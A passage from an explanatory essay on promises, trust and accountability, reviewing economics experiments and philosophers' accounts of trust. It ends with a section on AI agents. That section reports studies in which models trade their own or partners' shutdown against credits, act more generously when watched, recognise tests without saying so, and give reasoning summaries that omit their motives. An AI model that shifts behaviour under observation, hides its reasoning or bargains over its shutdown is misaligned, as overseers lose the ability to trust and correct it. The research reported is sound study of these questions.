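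Charness and Dufwenberg explained this by guilt over disappointed expectations, which is what Battigalli and Dufwenberg's formula describes. If Bob thinks Ann is 80 percent sure that he will roll, he thinks she expects $8, because rolling is worth $10 to her on average. If he keeps the money, he gains $4 and she gets $8 less than he thinks she expected, so he rolls if his guilt over each dollar of her disappointment outweighs a gain of 50 cents. If he thinks she is only 40 percent sure, it has to outweigh a gain of a dollar. On this view, a promise works because it makes Ann more confident and Bob knows it does.

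Bobs who chose to roll did think that the Anns had expected it more. In the $5 game with messages from Bob, their average guess was 73 percent, compared with 45 percent among those who kept the money. But the guesses might be a result of the choice instead of its cause, since a man who means to roll may assume that others can see he is the type. The promises were not random either, and honest people may be likelier to make them. Moreover, Bobs who promised guessed 63 percent on average and those who did not guessed 55, which is a small gap beside the one between 79 and 33 percent. (The question was about what all the trusting Anns believed, so it may have missed some of what a promise did to one particular Ann.)

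In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises*, Vanberg (2008) varied the promise while keeping the expectations almost the same. He had 192 students in Jena play eight rounds, each with a new partner. Partners exchanged short messages, and most students promised to roll a die if they got the chance. A random draw then gave one member of each pair the choice between keeping €14 and rolling.

In half of the pairs, the person with the choice got a new partner. He knew about the switch and could read what her previous partner had promised her. She did not know about the switch, so her expectations could depend only on the promise she had received. If people keep promises just to avoid disappointing others, he should treat her as he would have treated his original partner.

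On average, participants were less generous to the new partner. Among those who had made a promise, 73 percent rolled for the person they had promised, and 54 percent rolled for a stranger who had received the same promise from somebody else. They thought their own partners expected a roll slightly more than the strangers did, averaging 0.80 against 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. Vanberg found that this gap was not statistically significant. With only six sessions to compare, his test could have missed a real difference, but a four-point gap in expectations would hardly explain a 19-point gap in behaviour.

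Among people who chatted without promising, 52 percent rolled for their own partners and about 55 percent for strangers. If people rolled because chatting had created a bond, those who made no promise should also have favoured their own partners. These groups were small, and people who avoid promising may be less sociable, but the result counts against the idea that friendliness alone explains why those who promised favoured their partners.

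Even so, a majority of promisors rolled for strangers to whom they had promised nothing, and about a quarter broke their word to their own partners for an extra €4. The promise seems to have changed the choice of roughly one person in five. The effect is modest, but it depends on who received the promise, as one would expect if the promise gave that person a claim.

### One-sided promises and agreements

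Expectations also mattered. In *Promises and expectations*, Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) varied them at random while keeping each person who promised paired with the person who received the promise. Their 280 students in Los Angeles played a game in which one partner could send messages and later give the other up to $12. After the promise, a random device determined whether the giver would be able to give anything. Both partners learned whether the chance of being able to give was five in six or one in six. The giver then chose how much to give if it was possible.

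A recipient who knows there is only a one-in-six chance that giving will be possible can't expect much, although the promise is the same and the giver is just as able to keep it when giving is possible. Givers who had made a promise gave an average of $7.08 when the recipient had reason to expect more, and $6.48 when she had reason to expect less. Recipients found out afterwards whether giving had been possible, so givers couldn't blame bad luck if they chose not to give. Among givers who had made no promise, the difference was not significant.

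The 60-cent effect is small, and each giver answered for both chances, which may have prompted some to give two different answers. Ederer and Stremitzer mention another experiment that avoided this problem and had similar results. They conclude that people mind disappointing others' expectations mainly when their own promise supports those expectations. If they are right, the two explanations are less opposed than they look, because my promise makes me answerable for your expectations, and letting you down is worse the more you count on me.

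In *Promises, Expectations & Causation*, Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2018) tried to vary both promises and expectations. They repeated Vanberg's game with 192 students in Rome, but told them that the chance of a switch was either 25 or 75 percent. Recipients who had been promised a roll had higher expectations when a switch was unlikely, averaging 0.74 against 0.55. Participants again kept their own promises more often than they acted on someone else's, but higher expectations did not make them more likely to keep a promise.

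A later experiment in Rome, with 226 students, switched partners in the original game with Ann and Bob and got the opposite result. Bobs who had made a promise rolled 74 percent of the time for their own partners and 70 percent of the time for new partners who had received someone else's promise. The difference was not significant. They rolled only 59 percent of the time for new partners who had received no promise. Here Bobs seemed to respond to their partners' expectations, regardless of who had made the promise.

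The most likely explanation is that the games differed in who could send messages. In the two experiments where people cared about their own word, both partners wrote, and either might have ended up making the choice. They could exchange promises and reach an agreement. In the original game and the one in Los Angeles, only one partner could write. An agreement that two people make together is closer to Gilbert's joint commitment than a one-sided assurance is, and it seems to create a claim more reliably. But the researchers arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, and the games also differ in other ways.

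The wording of a message also matters. *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008) let participants send either a ready-made promise or nothing. People then behaved much as they had without messages, perhaps because someone who ticks a box has not really addressed anyone.

### When a price or a contract replaces an obligation

The best-known evidence that a penalty can displace a sense of obligation comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa. Parents sometimes collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay with them. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) recorded late arrivals for four weeks. Six centres then began fining parents 10 shekels for being more than ten minutes late, and the other four changed nothing.

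Lateness in the six centres rose over the next few weeks to about twice its earlier level. When the centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, lateness stayed at that level. It looks as if parents had seen the teacher's time as something they had no right to take, then came to see it as something they could buy, and kept that attitude after the fine ended.

Gneezy and Rustichini also considered an explanation that doesn't involve obligation. Before the fine, parents did not know what the centre would do about repeated lateness, and a cautious parent might have worried that it would expel her child. She learned from the small fine that the worst consequence was 10 shekels. Even Ada would then come late more often, and she would still know this after the fine ended. The study measured only when parents arrived, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right. Ten centres in one city are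 also a small sample, and the fine was low compared with the monthly fee of about 1,400 shekels. A much higher fine would presumably have made parents punctual.

Laboratory experiments give more direct evidence of motive. In Falk and Kosfeld's *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), one participant had 120 points and could pass any number of them to another, who received double. The recipient could leave the decision to the giver or require a minimum. When the minimum was 10, givers who had to meet it passed on about 17.5 points on average, and givers who were free to choose passed on about 23. Many givers said they took the requirement as a sign of distrust. The requirement raised the amount the most selfish givers passed on, but it lowered the amount the others passed on by more.

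In *Hidden costs of control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment four times with 476 participants, and their results largely conflicted with the original ones. People resented control, but usually only a little, and recipients who imposed a minimum earned more than those who trusted. It seems that the size of control's hidden cost depends on the people involved, and that control can still benefit those who impose it.

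Contracts can also affect what people learn about each other. In *The Effects of Contracts on Interpersonal Trust*, Malhotra and Murnighan (2002) let some participants make binding contracts and others make agreements that nobody could enforce. Binding contracts produced much cooperation, but trust fell sharply when they were no longer available, because people had attributed their partner's good behaviour to the contract. Participants who had cooperated without enforcement had learned something about each other and continued to trust their partners.

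This experiment is better evidence about trust than about obligation. A partner under contract may have felt obliged to cooperate all along, but the other partner could not see that. Likewise, the baker who starts weighing Tom's sacks will never know whether Tom would have filled them anyway.

In *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012) surveyed fifty experiments and found that incentives sometimes strengthened people's concern for others, though they weakened it more often. One possible reason for the difference is that a fine can come with a message that the person has done something wrong, which supports the obligation. The Haifa centres attached no such message to their fines.

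### Punishment and disapproval in groups

People will pay to punish others even when they can't gain from it. In Fehr and Gächter's *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), 240 students played in groups of four. Each had 20 units and could keep them or put them into a project that paid every member 0.4 units for each unit invested. Each member earned the most by keeping everything. In half of the rounds, members could see what the others had invested and punish them, paying 1 unit for every 3 they took away.

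Investment fell over time without punishment and rose with it. Nobody met the same person twice, so those who punished could not expect better treatment in return. Yet 84 percent of the participants punished at least once, mostly targeting people who had invested less than average. Participants also reported a good deal of anger when Fehr and Gächter described a free rider to them. This fits resentment better than deterrence for one's own benefit. But we can't tell from the game whether those who were punished invested more because they accepted the complaint or to avoid losing another 3 units.

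In *Monetary and Nonmonetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism*, Masclet, Noussair and colleagues (2003) let participants in one version of the experiment assign points that expressed disapproval but took away no money. Contributions rose at first by about as much as they did with fines, but fines kept them higher over later rounds. So blame can lead people to contribute more without a material penalty, at least for a while. When a group stays together, though, disapproval may also warn a free rider that the others are about to stop contributing, and he would have a self-interested reason to heed that warning.

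The meaning of a punishment also depends on whether the person punished thinks it is deserved. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran the same game with 1,120 participants in 16 cities. In every city, people punished those who contributed less than they did. In some cities, such as Muscat and Athens, they also often punished those who contributed as much or more, which was rare in Boston and Melbourne. Some of this punishment seems to have been revenge, since people punished in one round tended to retaliate in the next. Where such punishment was common, the chance to punish raised contributions much less.

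Punishment of cooperators was more common in societies where people are more tolerant of tax evasion and fare-dodging, and where the rule of law is weaker. These correlations across 16 groups of students can't establish a cause. The rules of the game and the size of the fine were the same in Boston and Muscat, but a free rider who lost 3 units in Boston may usually have agreed that the others had a right to complain, while one in Muscat may have been more likely to see strangers taking his money.

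## When to rely on a partner, and what trust adds

People can rarely run an experiment on a potential partner before choosing one. The baker must order next year's flour based only on what he has seen of the millers so far. To decide whether to *rely* on a miller, he needs to know how likely she is to deliver. Whether he should also *trust* her is a further question, and philosophers disagree about what trust involves.

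### Disappointment and betrayal

Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) uses the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours to distinguish trust from reliance. Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they relied only on his habits. People who trust someone rely on that person's goodwill towards them, and can feel betrayed if it fails.

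People can rely on someone without trusting them, but they often do both at once. After someone has poisoned food in a local shop, customers may have to keep buying there and count on new security guards to scare the poisoner off. As Baier writes, "We can still rely where we no longer trust." Customers may also rely on the shopkeeper's wish for profits to make him careful, while trusting him to want them unharmed. Similarly, the baker may rely on Ada's interest in future orders and trust her not to put chalk in the flour.

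The philosopher Richard Holton objected that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. In 1994 he proposed that trust is reliance from a *participant stance*, his term for Strawson's participant attitude. On this view, the baker trusts Tom if he relies on Tom and would feel betrayed if Tom let him down. The trickster would not feel betrayed if his victim shut the door on him. But the baker could also trust Ada in this sense, and he would then feel betrayed when she sold his flour in the next town, though she would not understand why.

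Baier and Holton both treat trust as a kind of reliance. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* describes this as puzzling because people rely on others for practical reasons. If only one miller lives within a day's ride, the baker has a good reason to rely on him, but this doesn't make the miller any more trustworthy. The philosopher Kelsall drops reliance from the definition and holds that you trust someone if you believe she would keep a commitment if you relied on her to. A baker who has enough flour can therefore trust a miller without ordering anything from him.

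### Interest and commitment

The political scientist Russell Hardin based trust on self-interest in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002). He describes trust as *encapsulated interest* in a passage quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, meaning that I trust you because I think you want our relationship to continue, which gives you your own reasons to look after my interests. In this sense, the baker could trust Ada for six years but should have stopped trusting her when he decided to retire.

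Hardin's account fits much of business life, but it doesn't explain why the baker might be confident about Tom's last delivery, when there is no relationship left to continue. Hardin calls encapsulated interest one of the most important and common reasons for thinking someone trustworthy, so he allows that there are other reasons.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains that Katherine Hawley distinguished trust from reliance by the other person's commitment rather than their motives. Suppose a colleague regularly brings too much lunch to work because he misjudges quantities, and you come to count on the leftovers. If he eats everything one day, you go hungry, but he has not betrayed you, because he never committed to feeding you.

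Hawley tested definitions of trust by asking what they implied about distrust. You don't rely on your friends to buy you champagne five days a week, but it would be strange to say you distrust them, as the University of St Andrews points out in its summary of her work. According to Metapsychology's review of her 2019 book, *How To Be Trustworthy*, she thought you distrust someone if you believe they have a commitment but don't rely on them to meet it. Hawley also imagined an honourable opponent who campaigns openly to have her imprisoned for crimes she did not commit. He bears her ill will and she can't count on his help, but she doesn't have to distrust him.

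These accounts classify the baker's suppliers differently. The fond neighbour has goodwill towards the baker, so he can trust her in Baier's sense. But if she never agreed to supply him, then on Hawley's account he only relies on her. Ada and Tom both made a commitment, so he can trust either of them in Hawley's sense, whatever their motives. Hawley's account is closest to mutual accountability because a commitment gives the baker grounds to complain if a supplier breaks it. But he can trust someone in this sense even if, like Ada, they wouldn't accept the complaint.

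Hawley also distinguished being unreliable from being untrustworthy. If Tom's old cart sometimes breaks down, he may be less reliable than Ada but no less trustworthy.

### When the odds are good enough

The baker can decide whether to rely on a miller without settling what trust is. Let *G* be what he gains if she delivers, *L* what he loses if she doesn't, and *p* the chance that she delivers. If relying on nobody leaves him with 0, relying on her is worthwhile when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means that

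*p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

Suppose a baker gains 10 from a delivery and loses 40 without one, because he has already promised bread to his customers. Relying on the delivery is then worthwhile only if its probability is above 40/50, or 0.8. The same rule would apply to a firm or an artificial agent, since it depends only on the stakes and the chance that the partner delivers.

Now suppose that Ada delivers 99 percent of the time in ordinary weeks, but only 10 percent of the time when she could gain by selling elsewhere. Tom delivers 92 percent of the time in ordinary weeks and 80 percent when breach pays, because his cart is old and he sometimes gives in to temptation. These numbers are invented, but they show how the choice depends on how often breach pays:

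| Weeks in which breach pays | Ada delivers | Tom delivers | Baker's average result with Ada | Baker's average result with Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 92% | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| 5% | 94.6% | 91.4% | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| 9% | 91% | 91% | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 20% | 81.2% | 89.6% | 0.6 | 4.8 |
| 30% | 72.3% | 88.4% | −3.9 | 4.2 |
| 100% | 10% | 80% | −35.0 | 0.0 |

Ada is a better choice than Tom if breach is profitable in fewer than about 9 percent of weeks. Above about 21 percent, the baker would do better to buy from nobody than from her. Tom remains worth buying from until breach is profitable every week. So a baker in a district with steady prices can sensibly prefer Ada, even knowing that she cooperates out of self-interest.

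The table assumes that the baker orders without knowing which weeks are bad. If he always knew in advance, he should prefer Ada however common bad weeks were. He would order from her in ordinary weeks, at 9.5 instead of Tom's 6, and order nothing in bad ones, when Tom's 80 percent only just reaches the bar. Tom's whole advantage in this example comes from bad weeks that the baker doesn't see coming. If he had warning of half of them, Tom would become the better bet at about 17 percent instead of 9. (If Tom delivered 90 percent of the time in bad weeks, the baker would do best to use Ada in ordinary weeks and Tom in bad ones, provided Tom put up with this.)

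The baker may also not know whether a new miller is like Ada or like Tom. If he thinks the two are equally likely and she delivers in a week when breach pays, the odds become 8 to 1 that she is like Tom, because Tom delivers 80 percent of the time in such weeks and Ada 10 percent. A delivery in an ordinary week is very slight evidence that she is like Ada, and it would take about 28 in a row to cancel the evidence from that one bad week. Her record in steady years is therefore poor evidence of what she will do in a bad one, and if the baker goes by punctuality alone, he will tend to pick Ada.

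### What happens after a breach

So far, a missed delivery has cost the baker 40, whoever missed it. Suppose Tom voluntarily covers half the loss, while Ada pays nothing. A failure by Tom then costs the baker 20, and the bar for relying on him falls to 20/30, or about 0.67. He becomes the better choice once breach is profitable in about 5 percent of weeks. If a court would make Ada pay the same amount, that threshold returns to 9 percent. Tom's sense of what he owes is therefore worth most to the baker where courts are slow or the loss is hard to prove.

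Money can't always repair lost trust. In the experiments in *Promises and Lies* (2006), people whose partners had been untrustworthy came to trust them again after a consistent run of trustworthy actions, and did so faster if the partner promised to change. If the partner had also deceived them, their trust never fully recovered, even with a promise, an apology and the same run of trustworthy actions. These results cover only the length of a laboratory game, but they suggest that a miller who sells elsewhere and admits it can regain more trust than one who falsely blames a broken axle.

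This also makes accountability more useful to the partner who accepts it. Tom's readiness to explain a failure gives the baker a reason to keep ordering from him, as long as the explanations are true. When Ada misses a delivery, the baker learns mainly that her incentives have changed, and he would do better to restore them than to ask for an apology.

### Leaving a safe partner

In *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* (1994), the psychologists Toshio and Midori Yamagishi drew a different distinction, between assurance and trust. *Assurance* is the belief that a partner will cooperate because of her incentives. *Trust*, in their sense, is a tendency to judge partners favourably when one has too little information about them. They suggested that people who face uncertain dealings often commit themselves to a few partners whose cooperation is assured. This is safe, but it becomes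 a disadvantage as the opportunities they miss elsewhere grow.

Suppose the baker has a safe supplier worth 6 a week to him, and a stranger offers flour that would bring him 10 if she delivers and lose him 40 if she doesn't. Switching means giving up the 6, so under the reliance rule the chance that she delivers must be at least (40 + 6)/(10 + 40), or 0.92. If her flour would bring him 30, the threshold drops to 46/70, or about 0.66. A baker who thinks strangers deliver 70 percent of the time will then switch, but one who thinks they deliver 60 percent of the time will stay with his supplier. Even if strangers in fact deliver 90 percent of the time, he will never find out, because he never buys from one.

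Yamagishi expected this sort of trust to be more common in the United States than in Japan, where he thought people depended more on lasting relationships. In the survey he ran with Midori Yamagishi, Americans expressed more trust in people in general, and Japanese respondents found it more useful to deal with others through personal relations. In a later chapter on civil society, Yamagishi reports that surveys and experiments consistently find noticeably lower general trust in Japan, although many scholars had assumed otherwise. In a comparison described in the World Economic Forum's *This is how trust changes across cultures* (2018), Japanese participants were more willing than British ones to make costly commitments to a relationship when these lowered their financial risk, which fits his theory.

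This evidence supports the distinction better than it supports the explanation. Two countries differ in many ways besides how much people depend on lasting relationships, and someone might pay to reduce risk because she dislikes risk. Yamagishi's distinction also differs from the one between Tom and Ada. Assurance is confidence in someone like Ada, but a person can think well of strangers in general without having a view on whether they consider themselves answerable to her.

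Learning whether a stranger deserves trust requires taking a chance on her. In *Trust Building via Risk Taking*, Cook, Yamagishi and colleagues define trust building as the process by which people turn risky dealings into relations where they trust each other and honour that trust. They point out that trusting always involves some risk when there is no monitoring or sanctions. The baker might therefore begin with small orders that he doesn't check. This limits his losses, but it also means Ada has little to gain by cheating. She would fill every small order perfectly if she expected a large one to follow.

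### Cases nobody foresaw

The percentages for Ada and Tom depend on everyone knowing what counts as delivering. In many relationships, nobody could write that down. Baier points out that a contract can cover only the contingencies that the parties imagine. A householder with a blocked drain would not think of making the plumber promise not to blow her up, and she could not list the methods he may use unless she were a competent plumber herself. Even a simple errand can need judgement. A child who goes to post an important letter may find the mailbox sealed for security, as people in Washington did on Inauguration Day. His parent trusts him to bring the letter home instead of leaving it on top.

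For Baier, trusting someone means letting them take care of something you value, with some discretion over how they do it. Keeping a promise strictly can show bad judgement. She imagines a friend who turns up to help her move house, as he had promised, and says he has left his suddenly sick mother alone to do so. Baier would accept no more promises from him. The person who receives a promise needs judgement too. Shylock, the moneylender in *The Merchant of Venice*, kept to the letter of his agreement but was not a trustworthy party to it, because he insisted on its terms without goodwill.

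Mutual accountability helps because it gives a partner a question to ask when the agreement doesn't cover a situation. If the bridge is down and the long road would double the cost of the journey, Tom can ask himself what he could later justify to the baker. Ada asks what would serve her own interests, which gives the baker what he wants only if her interests happen to match his. But neither goodwill nor accountability guarantees good judgement, and a well-meaning person may go beyond what they were trusted to do. Baier's example is a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and paints it.

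Discretion also makes it easier for a dishonest partner to hide wrongdoing. Baier thinks that people who trust are especially vulnerable to harm they have not yet noticed and to disguised ill will. A plumber who has done bad work on purpose can call it an honest mistake, keep his customer's trust and cheat her again.

People often trust the wrong person because they rely on a sign that someone else can exploit. *Whom Can We Trust?*, a collection of research on trust, reports that immigrants are often victimised by people from their own country whom they depend on and at first trusted. The book also describes experiments in Kampala, Uganda, on why people cooperate more within their own ethnic group. The results suggested that they do so because of the group's norms and the sanctions that enforce them, not simply because they prefer similar people. If that is right, a shared background is a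 good sign only while the group can still punish a member who cheats.

Misplaced distrust can do as much harm as misplaced trust. If breach is profitable in 30 percent of weeks, a baker who mistakes someone like Ada for someone like Tom loses 3.9 a week by relying on her. If he mistakes someone like Tom for someone like Ada, he misses a gain of 4.2 a week. He should therefore rely on a stranger if the chance that the stranger is like Tom is at least 48 percent. In practice he may be more cautious, because he sees what he loses through misplaced trust but doesn't see the gains he missed.

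Trust can also hold a bad relationship together. Baier has in mind wives who depended on their husbands for money and safety, and servants and slaves whose masters trusted them to cook. She proposes that a trust relationship is morally bad to the extent that either party relies on something in the other that would weaken if the other knew of that reliance. Telling Tom that the baker relies on his pride in his work will probably strengthen that pride, but telling him will end the arrangement if the baker relies on his not knowing what flour sells for in the next town.

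An open modus vivendi can pass this test. Ada knows that the baker counts on her wanting orders, and she doesn't mind. A modus vivendi that depends on fear is more likely to fail, because most people will look for a way out once they learn that someone is counting on their fear. Baier allows exceptions, such as the fear of punishment that helps keep people from open crime. She also admits that the test assumes people have a normal amount of pride, and that without it some horrendous relationships might pass.

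### Checking on a partner

Baier advises giving almost no discretion to a partner who is held only by fear of penalties, since she could use it to escape them. So with Ada, the baker should write precise terms, weigh the sacks and charge her for missed deliveries. Suppose breach is profitable in 20 percent of weeks, and these checks cost him 2 a week but raise her deliveries in those weeks from 10 to 80 percent. His average result with her then rises from 0.6 to 5.6, which is better than the 4.8 he gets from Tom without any checks. Ada has no reason to take offence, because she never claimed to have any other motive.

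If the baker does the same to Tom and nothing changes, he has wasted 2 a week. But Tom may think the baker no longer believes his word, and try less hard to keep it. If Tom's deliveries in bad weeks drop from 80 to 60 percent, the baker's result falls from 4.8 to 0.8. This is a pessimistic case, since most people in the experiments on control resented it only a little.

The baker should still check on Tom sometimes. Tom may fall short because he was tempted or because his cart broke, and the baker can't ask him to answer for a shortfall that nobody has noticed. *Baier's Hume* lists two opposite faults among those Baier found in trusting relationships. Trust can shrink into constant checking and testing, or people can be so afraid of insulting the person they trust that they never check at all.

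How the baker checks may matter as much as how often. If the town weighs every miller's sacks on a public scale, Tom has little reason to think anyone is accusing him, and he can use the scale to disprove a false complaint. Institutions like this also protect people who know nothing about each other's motives. *Whom Can We Trust?* argues that such institutions are generally the best defence against the untrustworthy. Its examples include the medieval Maghribi traders, whose rules for long-distance trade worked partly because a trader who betrayed the others was likely to lose friends and standing as well as income. A state that enforces agreements can also let strangers start with small risks and learn about each other before taking larger ones.

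Tom also has to help maintain trust. Baier thinks that little destroys it faster than pairing an unforgiving person with someone who can't bear criticism. The baker has to overlook some poor deliveries, and Tom has to forgive a few unfair complaints. If Tom treats every question about the weight as an insult, the baker will have to stop asking or find another miller.

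## What moves artificial agents to cooperate, and whether they can be held to account

Suppose the mill starts taking orders through an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to read messages, make decisions and act on them. The agent sends ten sacks every Monday. As with Ada and Tom, a long record of punctual deliveries fits several motives. But the baker knows less about what those motives could be, because he can't assume that an artificial agent wants money, orders or a good name.

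### Why behaviour doesn't reveal a motive

In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) explain why it is hard to tell what leads one AI agent to help another. If two copies of the same model are working on separate tasks, and one gives up its own chance of success so that the other can finish, it may care about the other copy. Or it may want a result that both are working towards, and judge that the other is better placed to achieve it. It may also expect help in return, or a reputation that will bring help from others. The copies' similarity may also just make cooperation easier, since one can guess where the other will leave a message.

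These explanations predict different behavior when the two copies' goals conflict. A copy that cares about the other should keep helping it, while a copy that helped because they shared a goal should stop.

A failure to cooperate is just as ambiguous. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested eight models in an environment where they lost nothing by helping and were told to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17 percent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 percent. The researchers automated one side of the communication to separate models that were bad at the task from models that withheld information. Clear rules for communicating roughly doubled the performance of the models that were bad at the task, and small rewards for sharing helped those that withheld information. These are older models, but the result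 suggests that failures to cooperate aren't always selfish. Self-interest doesn't explain the withholding well either, because several of the models that did it gained nothing.

### Making rival motives predict different choices

Perrault and Wilder's method is to change an agent's situation in ways that should matter to one motive and not to another:

- **Publicity.** The researcher tells the agent that future partners will see its choice. The partner is the same as before, so care should be as strong as before, and any change in behaviour points to a concern for reputation.
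- **The kind of benefit.** The agent can give its partner more enjoyable work instead of money. Money might help the partner pursue a goal that both share, so giving up enjoyable work in a single encounter is better evidence of care.
- **A description that doesn't affect usefulness.** If the agent treats two equally useful partners differently, it seems to care about one more than the other. If it treats them alike, nothing follows, because it may care about both equally or about neither.
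- **A description that does affect usefulness.** If the agent ignores the difference, that counts against self-interest. If it responds, either motive could be responsible.

Each inference depends on an assumption that could be wrong. For example, an agent might take publicity as a hint about how it is supposed to behave. Perrault and Wilder therefore recommend combining several tests that rest on different assumptions.

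They tried the method in a simulated world where each running instance of a model has a balance of credits and pays 10 credits of upkeep a round. An instance whose balance falls below zero shuts down for good. The model chooses between two packages of work, each of which sets what it and another model will do and earn.

In one choice, the model has 9 credits and its partner has 20. The model can earn 1 credit, which leaves it with 0 after upkeep, so it survives. Or it can earn nothing and let its partner earn 10,000, in which case the model shuts down. In another choice, the partner is the one at risk. It has 9 credits, and the model can either earn 100 for itself or let the partner earn the 1 credit it needs. The researchers also measured how many credits the model would give up to get its partner 40, and whether it would do more of the work it liked less so that its partner could do less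 of it.

The partner was described in seven ways. The closest was the model's own "continuation", with the same *weights* (the numbers that training sets) and the same *context* (the text the model can read). A "fork" also had both, so only the word was different. The most distant was an unfamiliar model that had mostly spent its spare resources playing video games.

In the standard version, the partner would not learn what the model had chosen. In a second version, all choices were public. In a third, the researchers told the model that it was in a training evaluation that would score it by its average credits over many runs. Copies of a model could then raise their average by cooperating with one another.

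### What the three models did

When its choices were private, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol valued a partner's credits as highly as its own if the partner was its continuation, its fork or a model with similar goals. It gave other partners' credits less weight. It usually accepted its own shutdown to get its continuation 10,000 credits, but almost never for any other partner, including its fork. It also took on disliked work most often for its continuation, though only about half the time.

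Since the continuation and the fork were equally useful, Perrault and Wilder count this difference as evidence of concern for the partner. But Sol may have treated its continuation's credits as its own, much as a person saves for her own old age. Behavior that would be altruistic between two people may therefore be closer to prudence here. Perrault and Wilder themselves say that it is unclear where an artificial agent's self ends.

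Being close to Sol did not protect a partner either. Sol usually took 100 credits for itself even when this shut down its continuation, as if it would let either instance end to raise their combined balance. It also usually did this to a partner with similar capabilities, for no obvious reason, but it did so less than half the time with most other partners.

Publicity made Sol more generous to its partners. Sol gave their credits more weight and took on more disliked work for them, but it was no more willing to accept its own shutdown or to prevent a partner's. When the researchers told Sol that credits were its score, it became much less generous to almost everyone.

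Z.ai's GLM 5.3 behaved similarly. It showed some concern for keeping every kind of partner running, about as much in private as in public, which suggests a motive other than reputation. But it gave distant partners more credits and more of the preferred work when its choices were public.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was more like the fond neighbour. Even in private, it valued nearly every partner's credits as highly as its own, accepted its own shutdown for a partner's benefit and refused to let partners shut down. The main exception was the partner that played video games, which Fable was more willing to let shut down. Fable generally behaved much the same in public, so Perrault and Wilder conclude that its cooperation was mostly not instrumental. One of the public results is very uncertain, because Fable refused 43 of 48 requests to choose between its own shutdown and credits for its continuation.

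When Fable was scored on credits, it became more selective. It valued credits for its own copies above credits for other models, and became more willing to let a copy shut down if this earned more credits. Perrault and Wilder think Fable was trying to maximise the total credits for models like itself.

The researchers also checked whether the models' written reasoning mentioned the motives that seemed to explain their choices. They could read GLM's reasoning in full, and most of the effect of publicity came from answers that mentioned reputation or reciprocity. They had only summaries for the other two models. Some of Sol's changes in behaviour, including part of the effect of publicity, barely showed up in its summaries. Fable's summaries were more informative but still incomplete.

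Perrault and Wilder say that a change in framing can dramatically change what current models do, and that results from such a simple, artificial setting may not carry over to others. They don't claim to have found the models' lasting characters. GLM mentioned that it might be in a test or simulation in 19 percent of its ordinary private choices, and Fable did so in 4 percent. Sol mentioned it in only 4 of 400 responses, although the researchers had told it for about a third of them that it was in an evaluation, so a model may well recognise a test without mentioning it. The study is mainly useful as a method for studying later models, which developers may train to have steadier dispositions.

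### What a test of accountability would need

The experiment separates self-interest from care, but it doesn't test accountability, because the partner never acts. It can't accept a promise, complain about a broken one, listen to an excuse or release the model from an obligation. Fable might be very generous to its partners without accepting that they are entitled to demand anything of it.

A test of accountability would have to vary what the partner is entitled to while leaving the payoffs alone. Vanberg's experiment with switched partners and the baker's release of Tom suggest how to do this. Suppose an agent has promised a partner 40 credits, and researchers then change one circumstance at a time. Agents with a single motive should respond roughly as follows:

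| Circumstance | Self-interested agent | Caring agent | Accountable agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will learn whether it pays | Stops paying | Still pays | Still pays |
| The partner releases it but could still use the credits | Pays only if paying is still useful | Still pays | Feels free to stop |
| A different agent made the same promise to an equally needy partner | Treats both partners alike | Treats both partners alike | Gives priority to its own promise |
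| It has underpaid and the partner hasn't noticed | Keeps quiet | Helps if the partner needs it | Admits the shortfall and makes it up |

An agent's words would be weak evidence in such a test, because language models have learned from countless human apologies and can produce a good one whatever the explanation of their behaviour. Repairing a loss that nobody had asked about would be stronger evidence. Researchers would also have to include invalid demands, because an agent that gives in to every complaint isn't distinguishing valid demands from invalid ones. To test whether accountability is mutual, they could break a promise to the agent and see whether it protests, and whether it drops the protest when it hears a good excuse.

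Passing would not make an agent a good partner in every setting. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* recommends studying whether agents have a given property together with how that property affects what happens when they interact.

### Mechanisms for self-interested agents

People who don't know an agent's motives can try to make cooperation advantageous to it whatever those motives are. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of doing this in *CoopEval*. They told each of six models, all older than the three above, to maximise its own points, so the study assumed self-interest from the start. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, played four games, one of them a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

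With no mechanism in place, all the models except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected nearly every time. The researchers then added one mechanism at a time:

- *Repetition*: the same two models meet again with a probability of 80 percent after each round, and can see what happened in the last three rounds.
- *Reputation*: models change partners every round, but can see a new partner's recent record. In a fuller version, they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
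- *Mediation*: a model can let a mediator choose for it, and everyone knows the mediator's plan in advance.
- *Contract*: models agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

A simple mediator for the prisoner's dilemma would cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate, and defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. If both delegate, they get 2 points each, but if one stays out, she gets at most 1. A simple contract would require a player who defects on a cooperator to give the cooperator 2 points. The defector would then get 1 point instead of 3, which is less than the 2 she would get by cooperating. In the experiments, the models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

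The next table gives the models' average payoffs on a scale from 0 percent (everyone defects) to 100 percent (everyone cooperates). The last column shows the results when Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which more successful models became more common.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller records | 23% | not measured |
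| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | not measured |
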